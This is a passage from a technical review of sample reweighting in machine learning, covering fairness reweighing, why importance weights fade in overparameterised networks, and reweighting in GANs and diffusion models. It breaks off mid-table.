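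The minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points under all six classifiers, more than the majority's did in each case. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the decision tree had almost no gap in false negative rates before weighting. Reweighing made parity worse there by creating a gap of 4.3 points.

These results are strong evidence about the mechanism, but their sizes apply only to this design. The models had each person's group as an input, whereas Kamiran and Calders wanted the finished classifier not to use it. Without that input, a model in this simulation would have had to apply the same rule to both groups, because the other inputs were unrelated to group. Real inputs are often related to group, so leaving group out may change less. On the census records, removing sex from the inputs changed the decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

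### When the same weights correct an error

Reweighing can harm a group if the recorded difference between groups is real, but it may help if the difference is not real. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers the group's predicted risk and the model misses more of its cases. If doctors screen its members less often, the group may appear to have fewer cases than it has. Reweighing then raises its predicted risk and may partly correct the error.

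In the example of 100 people, at least four explanations could lie behind A's recorded rate of 25%.

| Explanation | What happened | Effect of reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference | A has 5 cases among 20 members | Moves predictions away from the truth |
| Missing people | A had 15 cases among 30 members, but 10 of the cases never entered the data | Makes the groups' rates equal, as they should be, but at 45% instead of 50% |
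| Unrecorded cases | A has 10 cases among 20 members, but doctors recorded half of them as healthy | Can restore correct decisions, but not correct probabilities |
| Both kinds of error | Healthy people are missing and some cases are unrecorded | Unpredictable, and possibly none |

The second explanation suits reweighing best. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias when a person's chance of entering the data depends only on group and outcome, and the overall share of positives is still correct. In the example that share is wrong, because the ten missing people were all positive. The exact correction would give each of A's recorded positive cases a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1.

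Unrecorded cases are harder to correct for, because they stay in the training set with the wrong label. Suppose A's ten true cases all have the same unmistakable symptoms, and doctors recorded five of them. A model trained without weights gives a person with these symptoms a 50% chance of being a case. With reweighing, the five recorded cases have a total weight of 9 and the five unrecorded ones have a total weight of 3.7, so the estimate rises to 71%. This is still below the true probability of 100%, but it is high enough for the right decision at a cut-off of 50%.

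Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. They assumed unlimited data, equal true rates in the two groups and equally noisy outcomes. If the only error is missing or mislabelled positives in the disadvantaged group, weighting up its recorded positives until their rate matches the other group's recovers the best classifier. Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing fails to address wrong labels. The two results appear to conflict partly because Blum and Stangl ask only for correct decisions, while Favier and colleagues ask whether the weights restore the original distribution.

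When the data has both missing records and wrong labels, weighting can fail to correct even the classifier's decisions. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of each group is truly positive. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 80 members, 20 of them truly positive. If 40 of the 60 negatives are missing from the data and half the positives are mislabeled as negative, 40 records remain, 10 of them labeled positive. The recorded positive rate is still 25%, so every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal false negative rates during training still recovers the best classifier here, if the disadvantaged group is small enough and the outcomes are not too noisy.

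We can infer little from these theorems about how well a particular model will respond to the weights. In simulations by Favier and colleagues, a random forest with reweighing did worse than expected even under selection bias, the case that suits the method. They suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do. The tree-based models tested by Ionescu and colleagues also responded less than logistic regression did.

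A user mainly needs evidence from outside the training set to choose between the explanations. A study that screened everyone in both groups with the same test would show whether the true rates differ. Information about who was tested and who decided on the labels would show whether cases could have been missed or left unrecorded. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) also offers weights that recover the best fair classifier, but the bias must be known to use them.

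The training set can sometimes rule out an explanation. If doctors had failed to record a random half of A's cases, no kind of patient in A could have a recorded rate much above 50%. If the records show a rate of 90% among A's patients with the clearest symptoms, then random under-recording missed at most a tenth of the cases, and A's true rate is at most 25%/0.9 = 28%. This follows from a theorem by Favier and colleagues, who assume that the errors do not depend on the patient's other characteristics. The argument would fail if doctors overlooked mainly mild cases.

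The choice of groups also matters. If only some hospitals failed to record cases, weighting by ethnicity may miss most of the error. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) suggests that a correction's success may depend on how closely reweighting the chosen subgroups can match the biased data to the unbiased test distribution.

Sometimes the data are accurate and the user still wants equal rates. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers may not charge women less than men, although male drivers have more accidents. Here, choosing p_target is a decision about how to treat people, and the law accepts the extra prediction errors.

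### Weights chosen for a fairness score

A user can search for weights that improve a particular measure of fairness instead of matching a distribution. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. Each candidate was a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for every combination of group and outcome. The algorithm trained a random forest with each list and scored the forest for predictive performance and fairness.

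They compared these evolved weights with reweighing and with equal weights on eleven datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. They measured the range and quality of the trade-offs each method offered between performance and fairness. The table gives the number of datasets on which the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives.

| Performance measure | Fairness measured by demographic parity | Fairness measured by false negative rates |
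|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Ranking of cases above non-cases (AUROC) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The benefit depended strongly on the fairness measure. Reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights under either measure. The comparison probably favours the evolved weights, because a thousand different weightings cover more trade-offs than a thousand retrainings with the same weights.

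Saini and colleagues think demographic parity was easier to improve because a model can achieve it by making fewer positive predictions. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to neither of the two members of group A and to three of the four members of group B. After reweighting, it gives one to only one member of B. The gap in positive prediction rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy stays at 67%, but still nobody in A gets a positive prediction, and one of the two that members of B lost was correct.

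### Does fairness carry over to another population?

A classifier may look fair on the weighted training set and then serve people with a different distribution. If only the prevalence within each group differs, equalised odds carries over and demographic parity generally does not, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved. The reason lies in how the rate of positive predictions arises in each group:

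rate of positive predictions = prevalence × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose a classifier has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. On the reweighted set from the earlier example, where each group's prevalence is 45%, it gives a positive prediction to 41.5% of each group. On the original 100 people, it gives a positive prediction to 27.5% of A and 45% of B, with the same error rates. With two groups, reweighing always moves their prevalences in opposite directions. A classifier that does better than chance in both groups therefore cannot have demographic parity on both the weighted and the unweighted data.

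In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points however much the prevalences changed, while the gap in positive predictions grew from almost zero to more than 20 points. They could restore demographic parity by estimating the new prevalences from unlabelled data and choosing a new cut-off for each group. On census records with a moderate artificial shift, this reduced the gap in positive predictions from 18.9 points to 1.3, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On simulated data, it raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15.

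The reverse problem occurs when the training set is biased and the population is fair. If A's rate is only 25% because some of its cases never entered the data, a perfect classifier shows a gap of 25 points on the training set and none in the population. Favier and colleagues prove that a fair model generally shows such a gap on data with this kind of selection bias. Forcing the gap to zero on the biased data would make the model less fair.

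A group's error rates also stop carrying over to a new population if the inputs of its positive or negative cases change. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* expresses the gap between two groups in a new population as the gap in the old population plus the difference in how the shift affects each group. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in both groups at one hospital, but at a second hospital it misses 12% in one group and 20% in the other. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the shift, and nothing measured at the first hospital would have revealed it.

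Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, derived an upper limit on how much the gap in error rates between groups can grow when the data distribution changes. For equalised odds, this limit depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, measured separately for the positive and negative cases of each of two groups. These four distances count equally, however few people each one covers. A reference set can therefore match the weighted training set well overall but differ from it in a small group, where the error rates may change a lot. To check for this, the user needs a reference set that records both groups and outcomes.

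Schumann and colleagues also found that two earlier studies had conflicting results on the same census data. One reported that fairness carried over to new tasks, while the other reported that it declined as accuracy in the new setting improved.

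## Does reweighting still work in large neural networks?

Reweighting works in large neural networks, but mainly while the network still makes errors on its training data. A small model has to get some training examples wrong, and the example weights influence which ones. Many large networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Once such a network gets every example right, there are no training errors for the example weights to influence, and with the usual loss functions the effect of the weights slowly fades.

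### How the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from counting cats 256 times as much as dogs to the reverse, and including equal weights. They trained the network nine times with each weighting, from different random starting points. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data.

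Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs classified more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the networks' weights and the share of test images they classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their starting points. The 82% figure uses the majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which tends to raise agreement because majority votes vary less than the labels from single networks.

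The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network memorised the wrong labels. In another test, they removed part of one class and gave the other class less weight to compensate, but the networks still favoured the larger class.

Three common training techniques had different effects:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence.
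- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through the network, preserved some influence in one type of network even after 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

They did not consider L2 regularisation a satisfactory solution, because the effect of the example weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target distribution.

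### Why the weights stop mattering

A dataset of two animals is enough to show the mechanism. Put a cat at x = −1 and a dog at x = 1, and give the dog a weight of 9. The model calculates a score, ax + b, and predicts "dog" if the score is positive. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once an example is well classified, the weighted loss is

e^(−(a − b)) + 9 × e^(−(a + b))

The first term is the loss on the cat and the second is the loss on the dog. For any a, the loss is lowest when b = ½ log 9 = 1.10, so the weight moves the boundary between the two predictions towards the cat, to x = −1.10/a. But a larger a always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing a. The boundary is at −0.22 when a = 5 and at −0.11 when a = 10, and it gradually approaches 0, where it would end up without weights.

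The point halfway between the animals is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Gradient descent approaches it very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 240 steps to reach a = 5 and about 37,000 to reach a = 10.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. It requires separable data, meaning that some straight boundary gets every training example right, and weights between two fixed positive limits. After t steps, the gap between the learned direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

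[log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M] / (γ* × log t)

Here n is the number of examples, M is the upper limit on the weights and γ* is the maximum margin. KL(p* ‖ w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normalised weights and p*, which measures how much each example helps to determine the maximum-margin boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast training converges but not the boundary it converges to. Training is fastest when the largest weights fall on the examples closest to the boundary.

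Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 9 is equivalent to including nine copies of it. The copies all lie in the same place, so adding them does not move the boundary that is furthest from the nearest examples.

For neural networks with some restrictions on their design, Xu and colleagues proved that the size of the margin approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. This doesn't prove that the networks learn the same boundary, because different boundaries can have equal margins. Byrd and Lipton's experiments are therefore still the main evidence that the predictions of real networks converge.

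If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the boundary. Suppose there were a second dog at x = −1.5, on the far side of the cat. No single boundary could classify all three animals correctly, so a would stop growing and the weights would still influence where the boundary settles. Xu and colleagues show that, in general, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that a linear model cannot separate.

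The example also shows how L2 regularisation keeps the weights effective. If the penalty stops a at 5, the boundary stays at −0.22. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, so a can keep growing. Xu and colleagues warn that keeping the weights effective with L2 regularisation may not make the model more accurate on new data, because the penalty also changes the margins.

### Why weights help early in training

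Weights help most early in training because they change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits apart only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it made all these distinctions by step 70.

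They explain the order with a simplified model that has a squared loss and treats each image's internal features as freely adjustable numbers. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction appears in the table of training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions among common classes are √R times as strong as those among rare classes. The delay between the first and last distinction, relative to the time of the first, is

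√R − 1 without weights

√2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1 with weights

Without weights, the last distinction takes 3.2 times as long to learn as the first when R = 10, and 10 times as long when R = 100. With weights, the ratio is 1.13 when R = 10 and 1.29 when R = 100, and it never exceeds 1.41, however rare the minority classes are. The model ends up with the same predictions with or without weights.

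The weights in this analysis are inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, which is flattening with λ = 0.5. Under the same equations, the full weights used in the MNIST experiment would make the model learn the distinctions among rare classes first. But the real network learned everything at roughly the same time, so the model explains the general pattern better than the exact timing. The results also depended on which digits were rare. When they were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start.

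The obvious remedy is early stopping, which uses a version of the network from before the weights lose their effect. Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks to recognise hair colour in 3,255 CelebA photographs and to distinguish 4,000 cats from 400 dogs. The smallest of the four groups in the CelebA photographs, defined by hair colour and gender, had only 33 members. They kept the version of each network that had the highest weighted accuracy on held-out images. Compared with training to the end, this raised accuracy on balanced test sets from 79.3% to 84.9% for hair colour and from 57.8% to 62.5% for cats and dogs.

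Early stopping takes little compute, but the best time to stop depends on the data and the network, and Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is any principled way to choose it. In practice, the user has to choose it using held-out data. A rare group may have only a handful of held-out examples, which makes the choice noisy.

### Changing the loss

A different loss function can keep the weights effective even after a network fits every example. Under an exponential loss, the dog's weight of 9 adds a fixed amount, log 9 = 2.2, to the dog's margin (its score in the correct direction) relative to the cat's. This difference becomes negligible as both margins grow. Wang and colleagues instead use a loss with a polynomial tail, which falls in proportion to 1/(margin)^α for well-classified examples, so a weight produces a lasting ratio between the margins. With α = 1, the dog's final margin is 9^(1/3)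 = 2.08 times the cat's, and the boundary stays at −0.35 however long training continues.

Because of the cube root, a ratio of 9 between the margins would require a weight of 9³ = 729. Wang and colleagues found the same cubic relationship in a more general analysis of two classes with many features. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about τ³ instead of the usual τ. With that weight, the error falls towards zero as the dataset and the number of features grow together, if the classes are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier can have an error of at least 12.5% under the same conditions.

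The experiments used weights raised to the power of 2 for hair colour and 1.5 for cats and dogs, which is the opposite of flattening them. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets for networks trained until they fitted every training example.

| Weights | Hair colour, cross-entropy | Hair colour, polynomial tail | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
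| None | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Raised to a power | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

The weights clearly helped only with the polynomial tail, as the theory predicts. But early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy did better on hair colour (84.9%) and almost as well on cats and dogs (62.5%). A new loss function therefore seems most useful when there is another reason to train to the end.

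*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and Paraskevas, 2021) changes the scores inside the loss instead. Its vector-scaling loss can multiply a class's score by a constant and add a constant to it. Under an exponential loss, adding a constant works like an ordinary weight, so its effect also fades, but multiplying has a lasting effect. If the loss multiplies the dog's score by 1/3, the dog needs three times the cat's margin to reach the same loss, and the boundary settles at −0.5.

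Kini and colleagues found that multiplying can harm the rare class at the start of training. The dog example illustrates why, since the factor of 1/3 also shrinks the dog's contribution to the first steps. An ordinary weight can compensate during this period.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the vector-scaling loss reached 69.3% on cats and dogs, slightly above the 67.3% of a fully tuned polynomial-tailed loss. It reached only 58.6% with settings from the range its creators recommended. Both losses therefore need careful tuning, which again requires held-out examples of the rare class.

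### Discarding examples instead of weighting them

Discarding part of the majority group can work better than reweighting when a network fits all its training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, and blond men are the smallest group, so a network can do well on average by using gender as a clue.

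Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four combinations of hair colour and gender equally and measured the error in the group with the highest error. This was 25.6% for the smallest network, which could not fit all its training data, and above 60% for networks large enough to fit everything. They then discarded photographs at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had an error of 15.1% in its worst group.

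Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require memorising fewer examples. A large network can classify by gender and memorise the few blond men as exceptions. Weighting makes these men count more but doesn't increase the number of exceptions. In the balanced subset, a rule based on gender would fail for half the photographs, so it would no longer reduce the number of examples to memorise. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the misleading clue contained no information.

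*Why Does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a different explanation, which doesn't require a misleading clue. It considers two classes that both follow bell curves. The most extreme of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the centre, compared with about 3.2 for 1,000 draws. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the nearest examples from each side, so the larger class pushes it towards the smaller one, by about 0.3 standard deviations in one dimension. Giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it, and the copies are no more extreme than the original, so reweighting cannot move the boundary back. Making the classes the same size removes the bias. If the classes have sharp edges instead of long tails, there is almost no bias.

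Discarding data reduces accuracy for everyone else. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, training on the balanced subset gave an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best network trained on all the data without weights. The benefit also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues discarded data, accuracy in the worst hair-colour group rose from 43.1% to 72.1%, but accuracy on cats and dogs fell slightly, from 60.5% to 58.5%.

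*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) also reports that accuracy sometimes declined over long training when examples were weighted, while accuracy with balanced subsets was steadier and depended less on regularisation. For models that cannot fit all their data, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends weighting over balanced subsets because it makes better use of the examples.

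Building a balanced subset requires group labels. A user who has only a reference set could use rejection sampling with the estimated weights instead.

### Retraining only the last layer

Weighting becomes more useful again if the user retrains only the network's last layer on a separate set of weighted examples. This layer is a linear classifier that takes features from the earlier layers as input. It has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot separate these examples.

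Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated which weight gives both classes the same error rate in this situation. Let q be the minority's share of the examples and δ the number of parameters per example. If majority examples have a weight of 1, the minority weight should be

ρ = (1 − q)/q + [(1 − q)/q − 1] × δ / (2q − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for the number of parameters. For a 20% minority and 0.2 parameters per example, the correction raises the weight from 4 to 4 + 3 × 0.2/(0.4 − 0.2) = 7.

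The formula simplifies to

ρ = [2(1 − q) − δ] / (2q − δ)

With 1,000 examples, 20% of them in the minority class, and 200 parameters, the minority weight that equalises the errors is (800 − 100)/(200 − 100) = 7. This is the ratio of the class sizes after subtracting half the number of parameters from each. For the same 20% minority, the weight rises from 5 at 0.1 parameters per example to 13 at 0.3. At 0.4 or above, the subtraction leaves nothing of the minority, and its error stays higher than the majority's however large the weight.

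The derivation assumes a squared loss, fewer parameters than examples, and two bell-shaped classes with the same spread in every direction. The table shows the results of Stromberg and colleagues' equations for a 20% minority, 0.2 parameters per example, and class centres four standard deviations apart.

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Minority weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
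| Minority weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Weighting is much better than discarding here, because discarding leaves only 400 of every 1,000 examples to fit the same number of parameters. But raising the weight from 4 to 7 equalises the errors almost entirely by increasing the majority's error. Stromberg and colleagues describe 7 as strongly outperforming 4 in this setting, yet by their equations it reduces the higher error by only about 0.1 percentage points. They also show that when the classes are very far apart, using no weights gives a lower worst-class error than using the formula, although all the errors are then tiny.

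Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real images by retraining the last layer of a network on small samples. In CelebA, the minority was the 21% of photographs that show straight hair. In CIFAR-10, the minority was aeroplanes, at 9%, and the majority was trucks. The networks had at least 128 features in the last layer, which would put δ far above the formula's limit for a sample of 20. But most of these features varied very little, so the researchers counted only the independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation. This "effective dimension" was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10.

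With 20 examples, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 for CelebA, where the ratio of class sizes is 3.8, and 21.5 for CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 10.1. Both weights led to a lower worst-class error than the ratios did. The formula predicted the best weight quite well on CIFAR-10 but less exactly on CelebA. Even with 1,000 examples, the best weight for CelebA differed from the ratio of class sizes, perhaps because the retraining and test images differed slightly.

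These results support using a larger weight when data are scarce. The exact numbers are uncertain because a CIFAR-10 sample of 20 contains only one or two aeroplanes, and because the 99% threshold is a rule of thumb that strongly affects the answer. The predicted limit appeared in another test, where deer were a 17% minority among horses. The effective dimension was 9, so the formula had no solution for 20 examples, and the two error rates did not meet at any weight up to 60.

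### Learning the weights and features together

So far, the weights have been known in advance. Having to estimate them for images creates a circular problem, which Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*. Estimating the weights requires good features instead of raw pixels. Those features come from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. Features from a network trained without weights carry over the bias of the training set.

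Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, updates the weights and the network in turn. In its simplest version, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch from the training set and another from a labelled reference set.
2. Calculate the network's current loss on every example in both batches.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the distribution of training losses resemble the distribution of reference losses.
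4. Update the network with these weights, then repeat with new batches.

The weights only have to make the two sets look alike in their current losses, not equal the true density ratio. Matching losses is much easier than matching whole images.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on training sets with many wrong labels, using 1,000 correctly labelled images as the reference set. With 40% of the labels wrong, weights estimated without learned features gave 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Weights estimated once, from the losses of a network trained without weights, gave 76%, and dynamic weights gave 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 11%, 47% and 54%.

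This success seems to conflict with the finding that the effect of weights fades during training, since the networks trained for 400 epochs. A likely explanation is that the method gave many mislabelled images weights close to zero, which worked more like discarding them. A weight of zero removes an example completely, and the maximum-margin result covers only weights that stay above a positive limit.

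The benefit was much smaller for class imbalance. When common classes had 100 times as many clothing pictures as rare ones, accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 84.0% with dynamic weights and 83.3% with the true weights. At a ratio of 200, the figures were 79.1%, 81.4% and 80.2%. Results varied by one to two percentage points between runs, so only the figures at a ratio of 200 suggest a real improvement.

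### Models trained for about one pass

Large language models often see most of their training text only about once. The fading described above should matter much less for them, because it comes from fitting the same examples repeatedly. When every example is new to the model and the weights are exact, each training step moves, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss on the reference distribution. This follows from the basic identity behind reweighting and holds however many parameters the model has. Rare examples with very large weights can still make the steps erratic.

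Experiments provide only indirect support. Byrd and Lipton, Wang and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues trained their image networks for between 100 and 1,000 passes over the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's training set had only 220 images, so even step 70 of their experiment came after about 18 passes.

The closest evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton, who adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model classified as equivalent took more than 100 epochs to settle, so a model trained for the usual time would still show a clear effect of the weights. Because the test used a small dataset and an already trained model, it does not establish how well weights work when a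 large model is trained from scratch in one pass.

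## How well does reweighting correct image and text generators?

Reweighting can greatly reduce the skew in an image generator's output, but it seldom eliminates it. Ordinary weights can also fail badly when the reference set has only a few hundred images. The effect on language models is harder to judge because the best-known method for weighting their training text was designed to improve performance on chosen tasks, and its main experiments did not measure social bias.

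### The first experiments on faces

Choi and colleagues applied their weights to a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one of which generates images while the other tries to tell them from real ones. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Use a classifier to estimate a weight for each biased image, as described earlier. Each reference image gets a weight of 1.
2. Pool the two sets and train the generator on random batches from the pool, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

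Exact weights average 1 over the biased distribution, so the weighted biased images and the reference images both represent p_ref. The pool of both sets therefore also represents p_ref, regardless of their sizes.

The experiments used three splits of CelebA. In the first two, women made up 90% or 80% of the biased set and half of the reference set. The third split was by gender and by whether the person had black hair. Its biased set had as many women as men, but only 15% of the people had black hair. Its reference set had equal numbers in all four combinations of gender and hair colour. The reference set was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the biased set, or roughly 3,400 to 34,000 photographs.

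For each combination, they compared four ways of training the generator:

- on both sets, with the estimated weights
- on both sets, with equal weights
- on the reference set alone
- on both sets, with a label on each image for the set it came from, so that a user can later request images with the reference label

To measure the skew that remained, they ran a separate gender classifier on 10,000 generated images at a time and calculated

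gap = √ Σ (group's share of generated images − group's share of the reference set)²

A generator that produces 67% women has a gap of √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24. The table shows how much the estimated weights reduced the gap, averaged over the four reference sizes.

| Biased set | Reduction compared with equal weights | Reduction compared with set labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
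| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

A network trained only on the reference set did not produce recognisable faces, even when that set was as large as the biased one. The set labels helped less than the weights, probably because a single label gives the network too little information about how the two sets differ.

A reduction of 49.3% still leaves about half of the gap. Weighting all examples equally also corrects part of the bias if the reference set is large. With the 90% set, women make up 70% of the pool when the two sets are the same size, compared with the 86% calculated earlier for a reference set a tenth of the size. If a generator produced 86% women, halving its gap from an even split would still leave 68%. Some runs did much better. In one sample of 100 faces from a weighted generator, the classifier counted 52 women, compared with 67 in a sample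 from an unweighted one.

An easier test used computer-drawn scenes. Floors were mostly red in the biased set and equally often red or blue in the reference set. Weighting cut the gap from 0.468 to 0.002. Floor colour is much easier to recognise than gender, so the classifier probably estimated the weights almost perfectly.

Choi and colleagues also used generated faces as extra training data for a classifier that predicts whether a person is labeled attractive in CelebA. Their measure of demographic disparity between women and men was 0.038 without extra faces, 0.032 with faces from an unweighted generator, and 0.002 with faces from a weighted generator. Accuracy fell from 79% to 75%.

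The weighted faces looked slightly worse. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and a bell curve summarises the features of each collection by their means m and covariances C. The distance is then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. Choi and colleagues calculated it against a balanced set of real faces, because using a set with 90% women would have given better scores to generators that reproduced the skew.

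Weighting makes the generated faces more varied in gender, but the men among them may resemble each other more because the generator learned from fewer photographs of men.

### Why ordinary weights did poorly in diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images. During training, a developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, up to the point where only noise is visible. A network learns the score, the direction in which to change each noisy image to make it more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps.

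Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, tested whether the weights from the GAN experiments also work here. Let x_0 be a clean image, x_t the same image at noise level t, and s(x_t, t) the network's score. For a single image, the network's training target is ∇log p(x_t | x_0), which points from the noisy image back towards the clean one. Ordinary weighting minimises

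E_bias[ w(x_0) × ‖s(x_t, t) − ∇log p(x_t | x_0)‖² ]

averaged over noise levels. With exact weights, the model would learn to generate images from p_ref.

The estimated weights were far from exact. In one test, the biased set had 40,000 face photographs from FFHQ, a collection from the photo site Flickr, and 80% of them showed women. The reference set had 5,000 photographs from a balanced collection. More than 75% of the biased images received a weight below 0.01. If the sets differ only in their gender shares, the correct weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for women and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for men, so no image should have a weight near 0.01.

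Kim and colleagues attribute the error to a density chasm, meaning that the two distributions are too easy to tell apart, and say the small number of reference images made it worse. The distance between the distributions is very unlikely to be the main cause, since the correct weights imply a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats. More likely, the classifier memorised which photographs belonged to which set. Weights this small remove most of the biased set from training, so the model learns almost entirely from the reference images.

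### Weights that depend on the noise level

Their solution was to estimate a separate density ratio for every noise level:

w_t(x_t) = p_ref,t(x_t) / p_bias,t(x_t)

p_ref,t and p_bias,t are the distributions of the noisy images. One classifier estimates all these ratios from a noisy image and its noise level. Noise makes the two distributions more alike and individual photographs harder to memorise. In a two-dimensional example with known ratios, the total error over all noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using the clean-data ratio at every level.

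These new weights are not enough by themselves, so the method also corrects the network's training target. It minimises

E_bias[ w_t(x_t) × ‖s(x_t, t) − ∇log p(x_t | x_0) − ∇log w_t(x_t)‖² ]

The added term is the difference between the two scores:

∇log w_t(x_t) = ∇log p_ref,t(x_t) − ∇log p_bias,t(x_t)

For a given noisy image, the original training targets average to the biased score ∇log p_bias,t(x_t). Adding the correction makes them average to the reference score.

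The example with 90% women shows why the correction is needed. Adding noise to a particular woman's photograph or a particular man's can be equally likely to produce the same noisy image. A network trained on the biased set learns to move that image towards a blend that is 90% the woman's face, because women's faces are nine times as common. Ordinary weights of 0.556 for women and 5 for men depend on the clean image, so they change the blend to 50% each. The weight w_t(x_t) depends only on the noisy image, so it is the same for both faces and the blend stays at 90% the woman's. The correction then moves the target to the 50% blend.

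For the same reason, a correctly specified model does not need weights under covariate shift. Multiplying all the errors at one input by the same number makes that input count more but doesn't change the best answer for it.

Kim and colleagues also train on the reference images, treating all the training images as draws from an equal mixture of the biased and reference distributions. The weight then becomes the relative density ratio with α = 0.5. They prove that, if the density ratios are exact, their objective has the same solution as ordinary score training on p_ref.

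### Results with diffusion models

Kim and colleagues tested the method on faces and on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. In the biased CIFAR collections, a few classes were common and the others increasingly rare. The model was not given the class labels, so class played the same role as gender in the face example. The table lists FID scores measured against a balanced collection.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 reference images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | CIFAR-100, 500 | FFHQ with 90% women, 500 | FFHQ with 90% women, 5,000 |
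|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 5.19 | 21.27 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
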